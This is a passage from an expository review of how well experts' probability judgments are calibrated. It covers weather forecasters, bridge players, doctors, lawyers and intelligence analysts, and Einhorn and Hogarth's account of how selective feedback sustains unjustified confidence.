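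On average the forecasters moved only about 20% of the way towards the PEATMOS probability, and their scores hardly improved, so their accuracy did not come simply from copying PEATMOS. PEATMOS scored slightly better than the forecasters in Great Falls and slightly worse in Seattle. Murphy and Winkler point out that it might have had more influence if the forecasters had seen it earlier.

Murphy and Winkler's figures for the final forecasts in Great Falls give this calibration record:

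| Stated chance of rain or snow | Number of forecasts | How often it rained or snowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 398 | 0.5% |
| 2% or 5% | 29 | 0% |
| 10% | 952 | 2% |
| 20% | 526 | 10% |
| 30% | 271 | 23% |
| 40% | 149 | 25% |
| 50% | 172 | 49% |
| 60% | 110 | 41% |
| 70% to 90% | 39 | 49% |

These forecasters were good at telling dry periods from wet ones, but they overstated the chance of rain almost everywhere. Their average forecast was 20%, and it rained or snowed in 12% of cases. In Seattle their average forecast was 35%, against an actual rate of 28%. The computer guidance they had there was further off, with an average of 43%. When it gave a probability of 80% or more, rain followed 54% of the time.

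Forecasters may overstate the chance of rain even when they judge it correctly. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that they hedge because people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet without one. Murphy and Winkler surveyed Weather Service forecasters across the country in 1972 and received 689 replies to 1,015 questionnaires. *Probability Forecasts* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) reports that about half of the forecasters were affected by how they thought the public interpreted their probabilities. Some moved their forecasts towards a plain yes or no, and others towards the usual frequency of rain.

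The Great Falls record is also smaller than it looks. Each turn on duty produced fifteen forecasts, one for each of three periods in five towns, so the 2,646 forecasts in the table come from fewer than 200 turns. One misjudged storm could make many forecasts inaccurate at once.

Even so, part of Murphy's explanation does not fit the record well. The Weather Bureau's excellent national curves date from 1967–68, five years before the Great Falls experiment. Growing experience can explain why those curves are better than the ones from the 1950s, but not why they are better than later ones. The difference between real work and experiments doesn't explain much either, since the Great Falls forecasters were on duty. Pooling forecasts from many offices might explain the gap. If some offices said 30% when the chance was 20%, and others said 30% when it was 40%, a national curve could look perfect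 while every office was wrong.

### Temperatures and the definition of rain

Forecasters have also done fairly well on temperature. In the same report, two experienced forecasters in Denver gave a range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the day's high or low, and a wider range that they thought had a 75% chance. Over 132 forecasts, the narrower ranges contained the actual temperature 45% of the time and the wider ones 73%. Most people do much worse on this kind of task. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that between 20% and 50% of true answers typically fall outside ranges that people say are 98% sure to contain them.

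Murphy and Winkler reversed the task for two other Denver forecasters, fixing the width of the range at 5 or 9 degrees Fahrenheit and asking for the probability that the temperature would fall within it. These probabilities were consistently too high, according to Lichtenstein and colleagues. With two people in each group, the difference between the groups may just reflect differences between individuals. But all four did the same job in the same office and could check their forecasts against the same thermometer, so good feedback did not guarantee good calibration on a new form of question.

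Weather forecasters can look well or badly calibrated depending on how rain is defined. Winkler and Murphy studied a year of forecasts from Hartford, Connecticut, but it wasn't clear whether the forecasters had meant to count a trace, less than a hundredth of an inch, as rain. When traces counted, the forecasts for six-hour periods were very well calibrated and those for twelve-hour periods were too low. When traces didn't count, the twelve-hour forecasts were very well calibrated and the six-hour forecasts were too high.

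Meteorologists still disagree about what the probability of rain means. *Through the Eyes of the Experts* reports that 43% of respondents to an online survey of meteorologists saw little or no consistency in its definition, and only 8% thought the profession used it consistently. They disagreed partly over whether the probability applied to a single point or to a whole warning area. A forecaster who gives the probability of rain somewhere in the county will often see a dry rain gauge and may wrongly conclude that her probabilities are too high.

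The general finding holds despite these problems. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from several American programmes that forecasters can state reliable probabilities for both precipitation and temperature. A later analysis, *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts*, found the Weather Service's rain forecasts relatively well calibrated and unbiased, but somewhat lacking in resolution and discrimination. The results varied with the season, how far ahead the forecast was, and whether a model or a person had made it. Good calibration with limited resolution is the pattern to expect if the forecasters had learned how often rain followed each probability they gave, but the weather was only partly predictable.

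### Rare weather

Kahneman and Klein noted that forecasters predict hail less well than rain. Hail and tornadoes may have less reliable warning signs. Both are also rare, which makes it hard to learn to predict them even if the signs are reliable.

A forecaster who gives tornadoes a 10% chance on days when the true frequency is 5% would need about a hundred such days before her record clearly showed the error. Over those days she would have expected ten tornadoes and seen about five. If she has ten such days a year, that will take a decade. Some tornadoes, such as those that cross empty land at night, may also go unreported, so good warnings would look like false alarms.

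Something similar happened with ordinary rain in Great Falls, which was dry that winter. The nine forecasters gave a probability of 70% or more only 39 times, or about four times each, and it rained about half of those times. None of them could have learned from four cases that her 70% or 80% meant 50%. But they said 10% or 20% nearly 1,500 times and still overstated the chance of rain, so having many cases isn't enough for good calibration.

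### Keren's bridge players

Bridge gives players a result every few minutes. Two pairs bid against each other in an auction for the right to try to win at least a certain number of the thirteen tricks. The player who wins the auction, the declarer, then plays both her own cards and her partner's. All four players know at once whether she has won enough tricks to make her contract.

In *Facing uncertainty in the game of bridge* (1987), Keren had tournament players use their own cards and the bidding to estimate the probability that the declarer would make the contract.

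| | Experts | Amateurs |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 16 | 28 |
| Judgments | 448 | 672 |
| Average confidence minus success rate | −4.6 points | +10.7 points |
| Share of ratings that expressed certainty | 2.5% | 29.2% |
| How often they were right when certain | 100% | 78% |
| Contracts that opponents made after a double | 1 of 26 | 8 of 17 |

The experts were slightly underconfident and the amateurs clearly overconfident. The two groups differed most when they claimed to be certain. The amateurs did so about 196 times and were wrong about 43 times. If they meant that the contract was sure to succeed, these ratings account for about 6 of their 10.7 points of overconfidence, and saying 80% instead would have removed over half of the total.

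The experts were right every time they claimed certainty, but they did so only about 11 times. A player who was right 78% of the time would get 11 out of 11 about once in fifteen tries. The experts stand out more for how seldom they claimed certainty.

The last row is the best evidence in the study, because it doesn't depend on players stating probabilities. A player who thinks her opponents will fail can double the contract, which raises their penalty if they fail and their score if they succeed. The opponents almost always failed when experts doubled, but succeeded nearly half the time when amateurs did. Even with so few doubles, luck would rarely produce a gap that wide. It shows that experts, besides being better at stating probabilities, were better at discrimination, which here means picking out the contracts that would fail.

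In both groups, however, several judgments concern the same contract. If all four players at a table rated each contract, the experts' 448 judgments cover only 112 contracts. The two groups' tasks probably also differed. An amateur has to predict whether another amateur will play the cards correctly, and even a contract that can't fail on paper can fail if the declarer miscounts. Expert declarers are more predictable. Amateurs should in principle learn to allow for such mistakes, but their task still contains an extra source of error.

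### Repeating the study in Warsaw

Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), in *Calibration and incentives*, repeated Keren's study with 190 amateurs at four tournaments in Warsaw. The 2,318 forecasts were poorly calibrated. The players made about 40% of the contracts they had called impossible or very unlikely, and only about 75% of those they had called certain or nearly certain, close to the 78% that Keren found. Their forecasts averaged 69%, roughly 8 points too high judging by the paper's regressions.

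Krawczyk and Wilamowski also tested whether the players were careless because nothing depended on their forecasts. At two tournaments, three randomly chosen players each received 100 zloty, about 23 euros, for taking part. At the other two, three randomly chosen players received up to 200 zloty depending on their Brier scores. Paying for accuracy made no significant difference. On one measure, players who could earn more for accuracy were about 2 points further off.

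This is weak evidence that incentives don't matter. A player at the paid tournaments had about an 8% chance of selection, so accuracy was worth little to her. There were also only two tournaments of each kind, and the cards differed between tournaments. Krawczyk and Wilamowski say that the players may have been motivated to predict well anyway.

Declarers, their partners and the defenders gave similar forecasts of whether the contract would succeed, and they made similar errors. Wishful thinking and pride in one's own skill cannot easily explain this. Declarers might overrate their own play, and their partners might be hopeful, but hopeful defenders should give low probabilities because they want the contract to fail. A simpler explanation is that amateurs trust the auction too much. If a pair has bid confidently to a high contract, everyone at the table may assume that they can make it.

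### Whether feedback explains the difference

Keren's amateurs and experts both learned the result of every contract within minutes. So did the players in Warsaw, but they were still badly calibrated, so rapid, unequivocal feedback was evidently not enough for them. Kahneman and Klein also require prolonged practice, so they could reply that the amateurs had played too little. Testing that reply would require knowing how many deals each player had played, and whether amateurs with thirty years of play are better calibrated than those with three.

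*Unskilled and optimistic* (Simons, 2013) found that more serious players kept overestimating their results despite feedback. Over two months, members of a local bridge club predicted their results before each session and received accurate feedback afterwards. They knew how good they were relative to the others and remembered their past results without bias, but they still predicted better results than they achieved. The weaker players overestimated the most. Simons suggests that the players were irrationally optimistic, expecting to "do better this time". He cites similar findings about chess players, whose expected tournament scores exceeded their actual ones, and football fans, who overrated their team week after week.

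Simons's players made a different judgment from Keren's. They predicted their own score for an evening, so they got one result per session instead of one per deal, and two months of sessions is little practice. Hope also plays a larger part in judgments about oneself, while the Warsaw defenders made the same errors as everyone else without any such hope. Simons's result does rule out one explanation, that overconfident players don't know their record. His players knew theirs and expected to beat it, much as Kahneman stayed confident about his officer candidates.

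Another possibility is that amateurs learn the results but never compare them with their own forecasts. Krawczyk and Wilamowski note that players rarely make such forecasts explicitly and never say them aloud before the end of play. A player who never states a probability can't notice that the contracts she would have rated at 90% fail too often. This would fit Benson and Önkal's finding that a tally of one's own accuracy improves calibration while outcomes alone do little. But the experts presumably kept no tally either, and they were well calibrated.

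The bridge experts may have relied on something other than outcome feedback, because many probabilities in bridge, such as the odds that the opponents' cards split evenly, can be calculated or looked up in a book. The scoring rules also reward bidding a contract only if it is likely enough to succeed, so good players have to think about probabilities all the time. An expert who says 70% may be reporting a calculation rather than an intuition corrected by years of results. If so, her calibration comes largely from mathematics that others worked out, and feedback may mostly have taught her to apply it.

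In their survey, Murphy and Winkler were interested in whether forecasters received information about the accuracy and reliability of their own probabilities. They cite a 1967 Weather Bureau memorandum on improving rain forecasts with a regional "verification printout". So at least some forecasters could see a record of their forecasts, which a person checking the sky each morning doesn't have. If feedback made them calibrated, the cause may have been this calibration feedback rather than the daily weather.

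Forecasters don't seem to learn a general skill of judging their own certainty. Keren reports that meteorologists were no better calibrated than students on general knowledge questions. This fits the view that people learn about a particular set of cases, but also the view that forecasters do well because of what their job supplies, such as computer guidance, local climate statistics and the same question to answer every day. A general knowledge quiz removes all of these at once, so it can't show which of them mattered.

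Selection could also produce some of the difference between experts and amateurs. People who misjudge their cards lose, and many of them never become experts or stop entering tournaments. Bookmakers who set bad odds lose money and may go out of business. Those who remain could be well calibrated because they always judged chances well, and feedback could mainly have removed the others. Keren compared different people at one time, so his data can't separate selection from learning. A better test would have been to retest the same 28 amateurs after several more years of play and see whether they still claimed certainty in 29% of their ratings.

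## Calibration records of clinicians and other professionals

A bridge player who overrates her cards finds out within minutes, when she fails to make her contract. A doctor who wrongly suspects pneumonia in a coughing patient may prescribe an antibiotic. If the patient then recovers, as he probably would have anyway, the doctor has no reason to think she was wrong. Doctors see thousands of patients over a career, so their records show how well long practice improves calibration when feedback is patchy.

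### Pneumonia in an outpatient clinic

*Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009; first published 1981) examined physicians treating possible pneumonia patients at an outpatient clinic. They overestimated the probability that their patients had pneumonia, but they responded to differences in how informative the symptoms were and appeared to use the base rate correctly.

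These findings are compatible, because a doctor can rank her patients well and still give them all probabilities that are too high.

Secondhand accounts of research on doctors and pneumonia are often less careful. According to *Overconfidence Erases Doc Advantage*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, only 20% of patients had pneumonia when their doctors were 88% confident that they did. These numbers describe one point on a calibration curve. They would give the doctors' typical error only if doctors were that sure about most patients, which is unlikely for people who come in with a cough. Mellers and colleagues also misdescribe the 1981 study, citing it as evidence that statisticians neglect base rates, although it was about physicians who seemed to use them properly.

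In *Physicians' Misunderstanding of Normal Findings*, a later paper, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead reported that clinicians misused normal findings when they managed patients with acute cough. They suggested that people have trouble thinking about absent problems, and that patients talk mostly about what is wrong with them. A doctor who counts a fever as evidence for pneumonia but forgets to count clear lungs as evidence against it will overestimate the probability of pneumonia. The later result is hard to reconcile with the 1981 finding that physicians were sensitive to both absent and present symptoms. Perhaps physicians knew that a normal finding was informative but gave it too little weight.

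### What clinicians judge well

Clinicians do better on some other questions about the same illnesses. In *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, Christensen-Szalanski, Diehr and colleagues (1982) found that experienced clinicians and physician assistants accurately judged the relative frequency of three cough-related diagnoses among outpatients. Clinicians know about every diagnosis they make, so they get plenty of information about how common each one is, but much less about whether a particular diagnosis was right.

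In Berwick and Thibodeau (1983), 56 paediatricians at different stages of training estimated the probability of a positive result for 392 chest x-rays and 595 throat cultures. About 29% of the x-rays and 33% of the cultures were positive. For x-rays, paediatricians with more training gave probabilities closer to the actual results and were better at distinguishing children whose x-rays would show pneumonia from those whose x-rays would not. For throat cultures, neither skill improved consistently with training.

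The two results were about equally common, so the base rate can't explain the difference. The speed of feedback might, because an x-ray is usually ready while the doctor still remembers the child, whereas a culture takes a day or more to grow. The signs of a throat infection might also be less informative, but formulas have outperformed clinicians by some of their largest margins in diagnosing throat infections, so doctors are probably failing to learn useful cues.

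Berwick and Thibodeau had an average of only about seven x-rays and eleven cultures from each paediatrician, and they compared people at different stages of training without following anyone through it. Training also includes lectures and supervision, so the improvement on x-rays may not have come from seeing results.

Intensive care gives doctors faster feedback about a more serious outcome. *Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit* compared how well four types of physician estimated newly admitted patients' chances of survival. All four groups were reasonably well calibrated. The most experienced and expert physicians did better overall, mainly in discrimination. The groups' calibration is what one would expect if doctors learned from outcomes that usually arrive within days or weeks. But intensive care doctors and outpatient doctors also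 see very different patients, and most people who come to an outpatient clinic with a cough don't have the serious disease the doctor is worried about.

### Estimates before and after a test

Doctors still overestimated the chance of disease in more recent research. *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a 2021 study in which practitioners read a clinical scenario and estimated the chance of disease before and after a test. Fully trained physicians put the chance of pneumonia at 95% after a positive x-ray, against 46–65% in the scientific literature, and at 50% after a negative one, against 10–19%. They put the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram at 50%, against 3–9%. Their estimates were more likely to be close to the evidence than those of residents or nurse practitioners.

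Doctors' estimates of the probability of pneumonia were too high after both positive and negative x-rays. Trusting x-rays too much can't explain this by itself, because it would have made their estimates too low after a negative result. This suggests that they thought pneumonia too likely before the x-ray, or gave the negative result too little weight.

*Assessing Physicians' Estimates of the Probability of Coronary Artery Disease* (Schulman, Escarce and colleagues, 1992) compared physicians' estimates for 250 patients with the prevalence of the disease in the literature. The physicians overestimated the probability for patients from groups where the disease was uncommon and underestimated it for patients from groups where it was common. They also told cases apart better among patients with typical cardiac chest pain than among those with atypical pain.

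Both studies used published rates as the right answers, so they compared doctors' estimates with the average for a given kind of patient. A doctor who examines a real patient may notice something that makes the patient unusual. This can't explain much of the error in the 2021 study, because the doctors had only the scenario.

Part of doctors' calibration error comes from inconsistency. Mellers and colleagues describe a study in which 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure for 45 written cases, five of which appeared twice. On the repeated cases, a practitioner's two estimates differed by more than 10 percentage points 38% of the time and by more than 20 points 13% of the time. This random variation makes a calibration curve too flat, because the patient's real chance tends to be lower than an unusually high estimate and higher than an unusually low one. Inconsistency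 doesn't explain why doctors overestimate on average.

### Lawyers

Litigators eventually learn how nearly every case ends. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked American lawyers to choose a case they expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months, name the minimum result that would count as a win, and give the probability of achieving that result or better. The researchers telephoned after the cases were over and got results from 481 lawyers in 44 states. Of the cases, 59% had settled out of court and 31% had gone to trial.

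The lawyers were 64% confident on average and reached their goals 57% of the time. That gap of about 7 points is similar to the 8 points by which the Great Falls forecasters overstated the chance of rain or snow. The lawyers' worse problem was that large differences in their confidence went with fairly small differences in results. Those who gave themselves a chance of 45% or less averaged 27% and succeeded in 48% of cases. Estimates between 46% and 65% were about right. Civil lawyers who gave themselves more than 75% averaged 81% and succeeded in 63% of cases.

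More experienced lawyers were no better calibrated. Those with ten years of practice or less were 65% confident and succeeded 57% of the time, while those with more than ten years were 63% confident and succeeded 55% of the time. Years of practice are a crude measure, since a lawyer with 30 years' experience may have chosen an unusual case. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues cite a 1990 Dutch study of criminal lawyers by Malsch, in which specialists were better calibrated than general practitioners. This fits Keren's argument that people learn best from feedback when the cases are related.

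The follow-up interviews suggest another reason lawyers might not learn. The researchers asked the lawyers whether they had achieved their minimum goal, without reminding them what they had said it was. About 66% said yes, although only 57% had achieved the goal they originally stated. Their average confidence had been 64%, so lawyers who relied on their memories would have thought they were almost perfectly calibrated. Two thirds of the 208 lawyers who fell short were pleased with the outcome. Some may have had good reasons to lower their goals as the evidence came out, but they could still no longer check their forecasts.

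Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that lawyers' duty to argue for their clients and their need to seem confident may also affect what lawyers believe. But civil plaintiffs' lawyers overestimated their success by 13.5 points and civil defence lawyers by only 2.5 points, though both are advocates. Plaintiffs' lawyers often work for a share of the winnings and can turn down weak cases. A lawyer who takes the cases that look best to her will tend to take ones she has overrated, even if her errors cancel out across all the cases she is offered.

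To try to reduce overconfidence, the researchers had 212 of the lawyers list reasons why they might fail and then give a probability. Their average confidence was 64.3%, the same as the other lawyers'.

The results cover only 56% of the 859 lawyers who completed the first interview, mostly because the courts postponed many trials past the end of the study. Cases that take longer may turn out differently, so the overall gap could be somewhat larger or smaller than 7 points.

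### Intelligence analysts

Shanteau listed intelligence analysts among the experts who perform poorly. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, found the opposite when they examined 1,514 forecasts from one strategic intelligence unit's reports between 2005 and 2011. The unit's analysts used numbers from 0/10 to 10/10 to express the likelihood of their forecasts, which is rare in intelligence work. For example, they might give a 1/10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Subject experts then determined what had happened.

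The analysts put 94% of the forecasts on the correct side of 50%. Their Brier score was 0.074, made up as follows:

- Uncertainty: 0.240
- Resolution: 0.182
- Reliability: 0.016

The resolution term is about three quarters of the uncertainty term, so the analysts' answers accounted for most of the uncertainty in the questions. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

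Most of the calibration error came from underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes corrected much of it by raising 60% to 75%, 75% to 90% and 90% to 100%, and lowering 40% to 25%, 25% to 10% and 10% to zero. This reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They chose the correction using the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably work less well on new ones. The original gap was larger than the 3 to 5 points for the US Weather Bureau's national rain forecasts, though the two studies averaged their gaps differently.

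The analysts did this well even though, according to Mandel and Barnes, organisations in their field seldom keep an objective scorecard of forecasts and don't routinely track outcomes. Analysts can learn some outcomes from the news, such as the start of a war, but if calibration required a systematic record of one's own forecasts, they should have done much worse.

Mandel and Barnes point to differences between the jobs of analysts and doctors. A forecast is one of the analyst's main products, while a doctor whose patient recovers is unlikely to question her own forecast. They also think analysts follow a norm of being informative without overstating. The analysts made few forecasts between 40% and 60%, which would have been safe but unhelpful, and were more cautious about difficult and important questions.

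*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up study of a larger set of 3,622 forecasts, found no support for the idea that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy. Easy topics were an obvious possible explanation because most pairs of countries don't go to war in any given six months, so a forecaster can score well by predicting that they won't. One of the first study's authors also noted in *Policy Options*, a Canadian magazine, that someone who is nearly always right can't easily be overconfident. In the follow-up, the 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely", which the researchers translated into numbers, were also very well calibrated and underconfident.

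Mellers and colleagues cite a comparison in which superforecasters, the top 2% of entrants in a series of forecasting tournaments, did roughly 30% better than US intelligence analysts on the same questions. Analysts who do well on the questions in their own reports may therefore still have missed information that others could use.

### Why clinicians overestimate disease

Missing feedback is one explanation for the doctors' errors. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) worked out when a person whose probabilities are consistent with one another should expect to be calibrated. She should always expect to be if she learns the outcome of each case before judging the next. Without outcome feedback, she should expect to be calibrated on a set of similar cases only if she thinks they are independent, meaning that learning the outcome of one would not change her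 probabilities for the others.

Suppose a doctor thinks that pneumonia affects either 10% or 50% of this winter's patients with a certain kind of cough, and that the two possibilities are equally likely. She should give the next patient a 30% chance. If she never learns any outcomes, she should say 30% for the next hundred patients, and she will be badly calibrated whichever rate is true. If she does learn the outcomes and one of the first ten patients has pneumonia, then by the laws of probability she should lower her estimate to about 11%. She could not have made that correction from the symptoms alone.

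This example shows how a sensible doctor can be wrong about a whole winter's patients, but not why doctors would usually be wrong in the same direction. Her 30% could just as easily have been too low, so something besides a lack of outcomes must account for the overestimates. Doctors also often order x-rays only for patients they already suspect of having the disease, so the outcomes they do see may mislead them.

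Another explanation is that doctors' work consists of decisions, such as whether to order a test or prescribe a drug, and they may have no practice in expressing their certainty as a probability. This fits the 1981 study, in which physicians responded sensibly to symptoms but gave probabilities that were too high. However, the numbers weren't arbitrary, as Christensen-Szalanski, Diehr and colleagues found that physicians were more likely to diagnose pneumonia and order an x-ray for patients to whom they had given a higher probability. Intensive care physicians were also reasonably well calibrated, though presumably few of them write down survival probabilities in ordinary practice. Like lack of feedback, lack of practice with numbers doesn't readily explain why estimates were too high, because clumsy estimates should be too low about as often.

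The cost of missing a disease does predict a direction. An untreated pneumonia can kill, while an unnecessary antibiotic usually does little harm, so a doctor may lean towards the more dangerous possibility. She doesn't need to change her probability to do this. If B is what a patient with pneumonia gains from treatment and H is the harm treatment does to a patient without it, she should treat when the probability p satisfies

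p × B > (1 − p) × H, which means p > H / (H + B)

If treating a sick patient does nine times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm, a doctor should treat anyone with more than a 10% chance of having the disease. She can do this without overstating the probability. Most of the physicians in Christensen-Szalanski, Diehr and colleagues' study appeared to use a threshold like this, although the thresholds varied a lot between physicians. A doctor who uses a low threshold and also raises her probability estimate counts the harm of missing a case twice.

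Fear of missing a case could explain why doctors overestimated the probability of disease after negative x-rays, since it would make them slow to rule the disease out. It explains Schulman and colleagues' results poorly, because missing coronary artery disease is also dangerous, yet physicians underestimated its probability in the patients most likely to have it.

Koehler, Brenner and Griffin (2002), in *The Calibration of Expert Judgment*, reviewed experts' probabilities outside the laboratory to see how well the heuristics and biases approach explained them. They found that the base rate and the difficulty of telling cases apart predict how experts in different professions are miscalibrated. In this account, people judge mainly by how strongly the evidence points to an outcome, and don't allow enough for how common the outcome is or how reliable that kind of evidence is. Experts should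 therefore overestimate rare events and underestimate common ones. Their probabilities should be too extreme when cases are hard to tell apart and not extreme enough when they are easy.

| Judgments | How often the event happened | How well judges separated cases | Expected error | Observed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain or snow in Great Falls | 12% | Fairly well | Too high | Too high |
| Lawyers' goals | 57% | Poorly | Too extreme | Too extreme |
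| Intelligence forecasts | About 40% or 60% | Very well | Not extreme enough | Not extreme enough |
| Coronary disease, low-risk patients | Seldom | Varied with type of chest pain | Too high | Too high |
| Coronary disease, high-risk patients | Often | Varied with type of chest pain | Too low | Too low |

(The intelligence forecasts' uncertainty term of 0.24 is what a base rate of either 40% or 60% gives.)

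This account fits the records well across professions with very different feedback, but some details don't fit. Mandel and Barnes found that analysts were more underconfident on harder forecasts, whereas this account predicts the reverse. Doctors who judged by the newest evidence should have underestimated the probability of pneumonia after a negative x-ray. And if the physicians in the 1981 study used base rates correctly, neglect of base rates can't explain why they overestimated.

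Koehler and colleagues' explanation may also be compatible with the one about feedback, if people neglect the base rate by default and good feedback corrects this. Doctors with a complete record of outcomes, for example, could discover that a certain kind of patient rarely has pneumonia and lower their estimates. The Great Falls forecasters are some evidence against this view, because they got quick results and still overstated the chance of rain in a dry winter.

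No single study separates all of these explanations. The most useful data come from cases where two of them lead to different predictions. The underestimates in Schulman and colleagues' study suggest that cost is not the whole explanation, and the lawyers' results show that learning how cases end is not enough for good calibration. Berwick and Thibodeau's comparison of x-rays and cultures holds the base rate nearly constant but leaves two possible causes, the speed of the results and the quality of the cues.

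### Why comparing professions can't isolate feedback

Weather forecasters learn outcomes quickly, while doctors often don't. Forecasters also state probabilities every day, can consult a computer's estimate, and can't change the weather. Doctors can change outcomes by treating their patients, choose which patients to test, and may be sued if they miss something. Any of these differences could make forecasters better calibrated. Only a handful of professions have good records, which is too few to separate the effects statistically, even if researchers agreed on how to measure each one.

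The studies also measured outcomes differently. Researchers checked the weather forecasts against a rain gauge, while experts in the intelligence study decided whether each event had occurred. About 20% of the numerical intelligence forecasts were too vague to judge clearly, and Mandel and Barnes left them out of the main analysis. Including them with partial scores worsened the Brier score from 0.074 to 0.090, which is still good. The lawyers set their own goals, so a cautious lawyer could make success likely by aiming low.

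Calibration also varies widely within professions. Among doctors with the same training, some were reasonably well calibrated about survival in intensive care, while others greatly overestimated the probability of pneumonia. Conclusions about feedback therefore depend on which groups are compared. Comparing meteorologists with outpatient doctors suggests that feedback matters, but comparing intelligence analysts with lawyers suggests that it doesn't.

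Even a perfect match between feedback and calibration across professions would not show that feedback improves calibration, because professions that get feedback also tend to be those that state probabilities. When people must write down a numerical probability for an event that others can check, it is easy to score them. Mandel and Barnes give the lack of numerical probabilities as one reason why intelligence organisations seldom keep score. A profession might therefore be well calibrated because its members see their scores or because they have to think in numbers every day, and its calibration record would look the same in either case.

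## When experts see only some outcomes, or cause them

Many professionals learn only from cases they chose themselves, as a personnel manager sees only the people he hired. Their decisions can also affect the outcomes of those cases.

### How an unskilled judge gets a good record

Hogarth worked on this problem in the 1970s with Hillel Einhorn, a colleague at the University of Chicago. In *Confidence in judgment* (1978), they asked why people are so confident in judgments that research has found to be poor. They built a model of someone who accepts the cases she rates above a cut-off, sees outcomes only for those, and gains confidence when they turn out well. Their 1981 review of decision research, *Behavioral Decision Theory*, summarizes how her success rate depends on the base rate, the share of cases she accepts, and the effect of accepting them, as well as on her skill.

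Take an admissions officer for a training programme. Her success rate has three parts:

success rate among those admitted = b + g + d

- b is the base rate, the share of all applicants who would succeed even if she rejected them.
- g is the gain from selection, or how much more often the people she picks would have succeeded anyway than applicants in general.
- d is the lift, or how much the programme itself raises an admitted person's chance of success.

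Only g reflects her skill, though it also depends on how selective she is. Suppose half of 1,000 applicants would succeed without the programme, and she admits 200. If her ratings are worthless and the programme has no effect, g and d are both zero, and 100 of the 200 succeed.

Suppose her scores correlate 0.4 with the applicants' potential, both follow a bell curve, and those in the top half for potential succeed. The people she admits are the top fifth by score, so their scores average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. Because the correlation is only 0.4, their potential averages only 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. Its standard deviation is about 0.94, compared with 1 for the whole pool. About 73% of them therefore have above-average potential for the pool, so about 145 of the 200 succeed and g is 23 points.

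The table adds three other officers. The last column shows what happens to the applicants they turn away, which they never see.

| Officer and programme | Base rate | Admitted | Correlation | Lift | Success among admitted | Success among rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 50% | 200 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Some skill | 50% | 200 | 0.4 | 0 | 73% | 44% |
| Some skill, fewer places | 50% | 50 | 0.4 | 0 | 81% | 48% |
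| No skill, helpful programme | 50% | 200 | 0 | 30 points | 80% | 50% |
| No skill, strong applicants | 80% | 200 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 80% |

The unskilled officer whose programme helps people and the unskilled officer with strong applicants both have better records than the skilled officer who also admits 200. The skilled officer could improve her record from 73% to 81% by admitting fewer people, without getting any better at judging applicants.

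Even the officer with a 50% success rate may feel encouraged, because after ten years of admitting 200 people a year by guesswork, the officer will have seen about 1,000 of them succeed. Einhorn and Hogarth describe experiments in which people who watched simulated opinion polls remembered how often something had happened rather than what share of the time it had. Working out a share requires attention to the times it didn't happen, which people tend to neglect.

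In Einhorn and Hogarth's model, people could learn and keep unjustified confidence under a wide range of conditions. The model shows how experience could produce the illusion of validity, but not how often it does. It can't explain Kahneman's confidence in his ratings of officer candidates, because he had seen how the candidates performed.

### Why the admitted cases can't settle it

An officer who knows only that 80% of the people she admitted succeeded can't work out three unknowns from that one number. She might compare the admitted people she rated highest with the rest. If her scores correlate 0.4 with potential, about 77% of her top 100 will succeed, compared with about 68% of the next 100. An officer without skill should see no difference on average.

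This test has two problems. With 100 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight, so she would need several years of records. The programme also may not help everyone equally. If an unskilled officer's favourites get the best mentors, the programme might lift their chances by 35 points and the others' by 25. The two groups' success rates would then be 85% and 75%, a gap about as large as the skilled officer's. More years of records wouldn't help, because the gap would be real and she would be wrong only about its cause.

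Einhorn and Hogarth describe a busy waiter in the same position, who believes he can tell which customers will tip generously and gives them better service. If good service brings bigger tips, his predictions will seem correct even if he can't predict tips at all. Einhorn called such situations "outcome-irrelevant learning structures", and the physician who spread typhoid with his hands was an extreme case. When people don't understand how outcomes arise, good outcomes can be useless or even harmful for correcting poor judgment.

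Einhorn and Hogarth suggest that the waiter could test his judgment by giving poor service to some customers he expects to tip well and good service to some he expects to tip badly. This costs him money if his judgment is good, so he has to risk income now to learn something that may help him later. Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that people would choose to learn even if they understood the problem.

The waiter could learn part of the answer without deliberately serving anyone poorly, by giving good service to a few of the customers he expects to tip badly. If they tip as well as his favourites do, his predictions weren't helping him identify better tippers. But in a busy restaurant, the extra attention has to come from other tables.

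### The patients nobody x-rayed

Doctors who decide which patients to x-ray also choose which cases they learn from. In *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic*, Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski (1981) studied physicians at an outpatient clinic who relied on chest x-rays to diagnose pneumonia but did not order them for every patient who had it. The physicians preferred to use the signs that were associated with pneumonia among the patients they had x-rayed, although the signs associated with it among all the patients who had it predicted the disease more accurately.

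Suppose, for example, that 40 of 1,000 coughing patients have pneumonia (these numbers are invented). Of those 40, 20 have a fever and 30 breathe rapidly. The physician x-rays only the 200 patients with a fever. She finds 20 cases of pneumonia, all with a fever and 15 with rapid breathing, so fever looks like the better sign. She misses the other 20 patients with pneumonia, 15 of whom breathe rapidly. She could still learn from her x-rays that rapid breathing matters, but not how little fever matters, because she has no x-rays of patients without it. Next winter she will again x-ray only patients with a fever, so every patient she diagnoses will have one.

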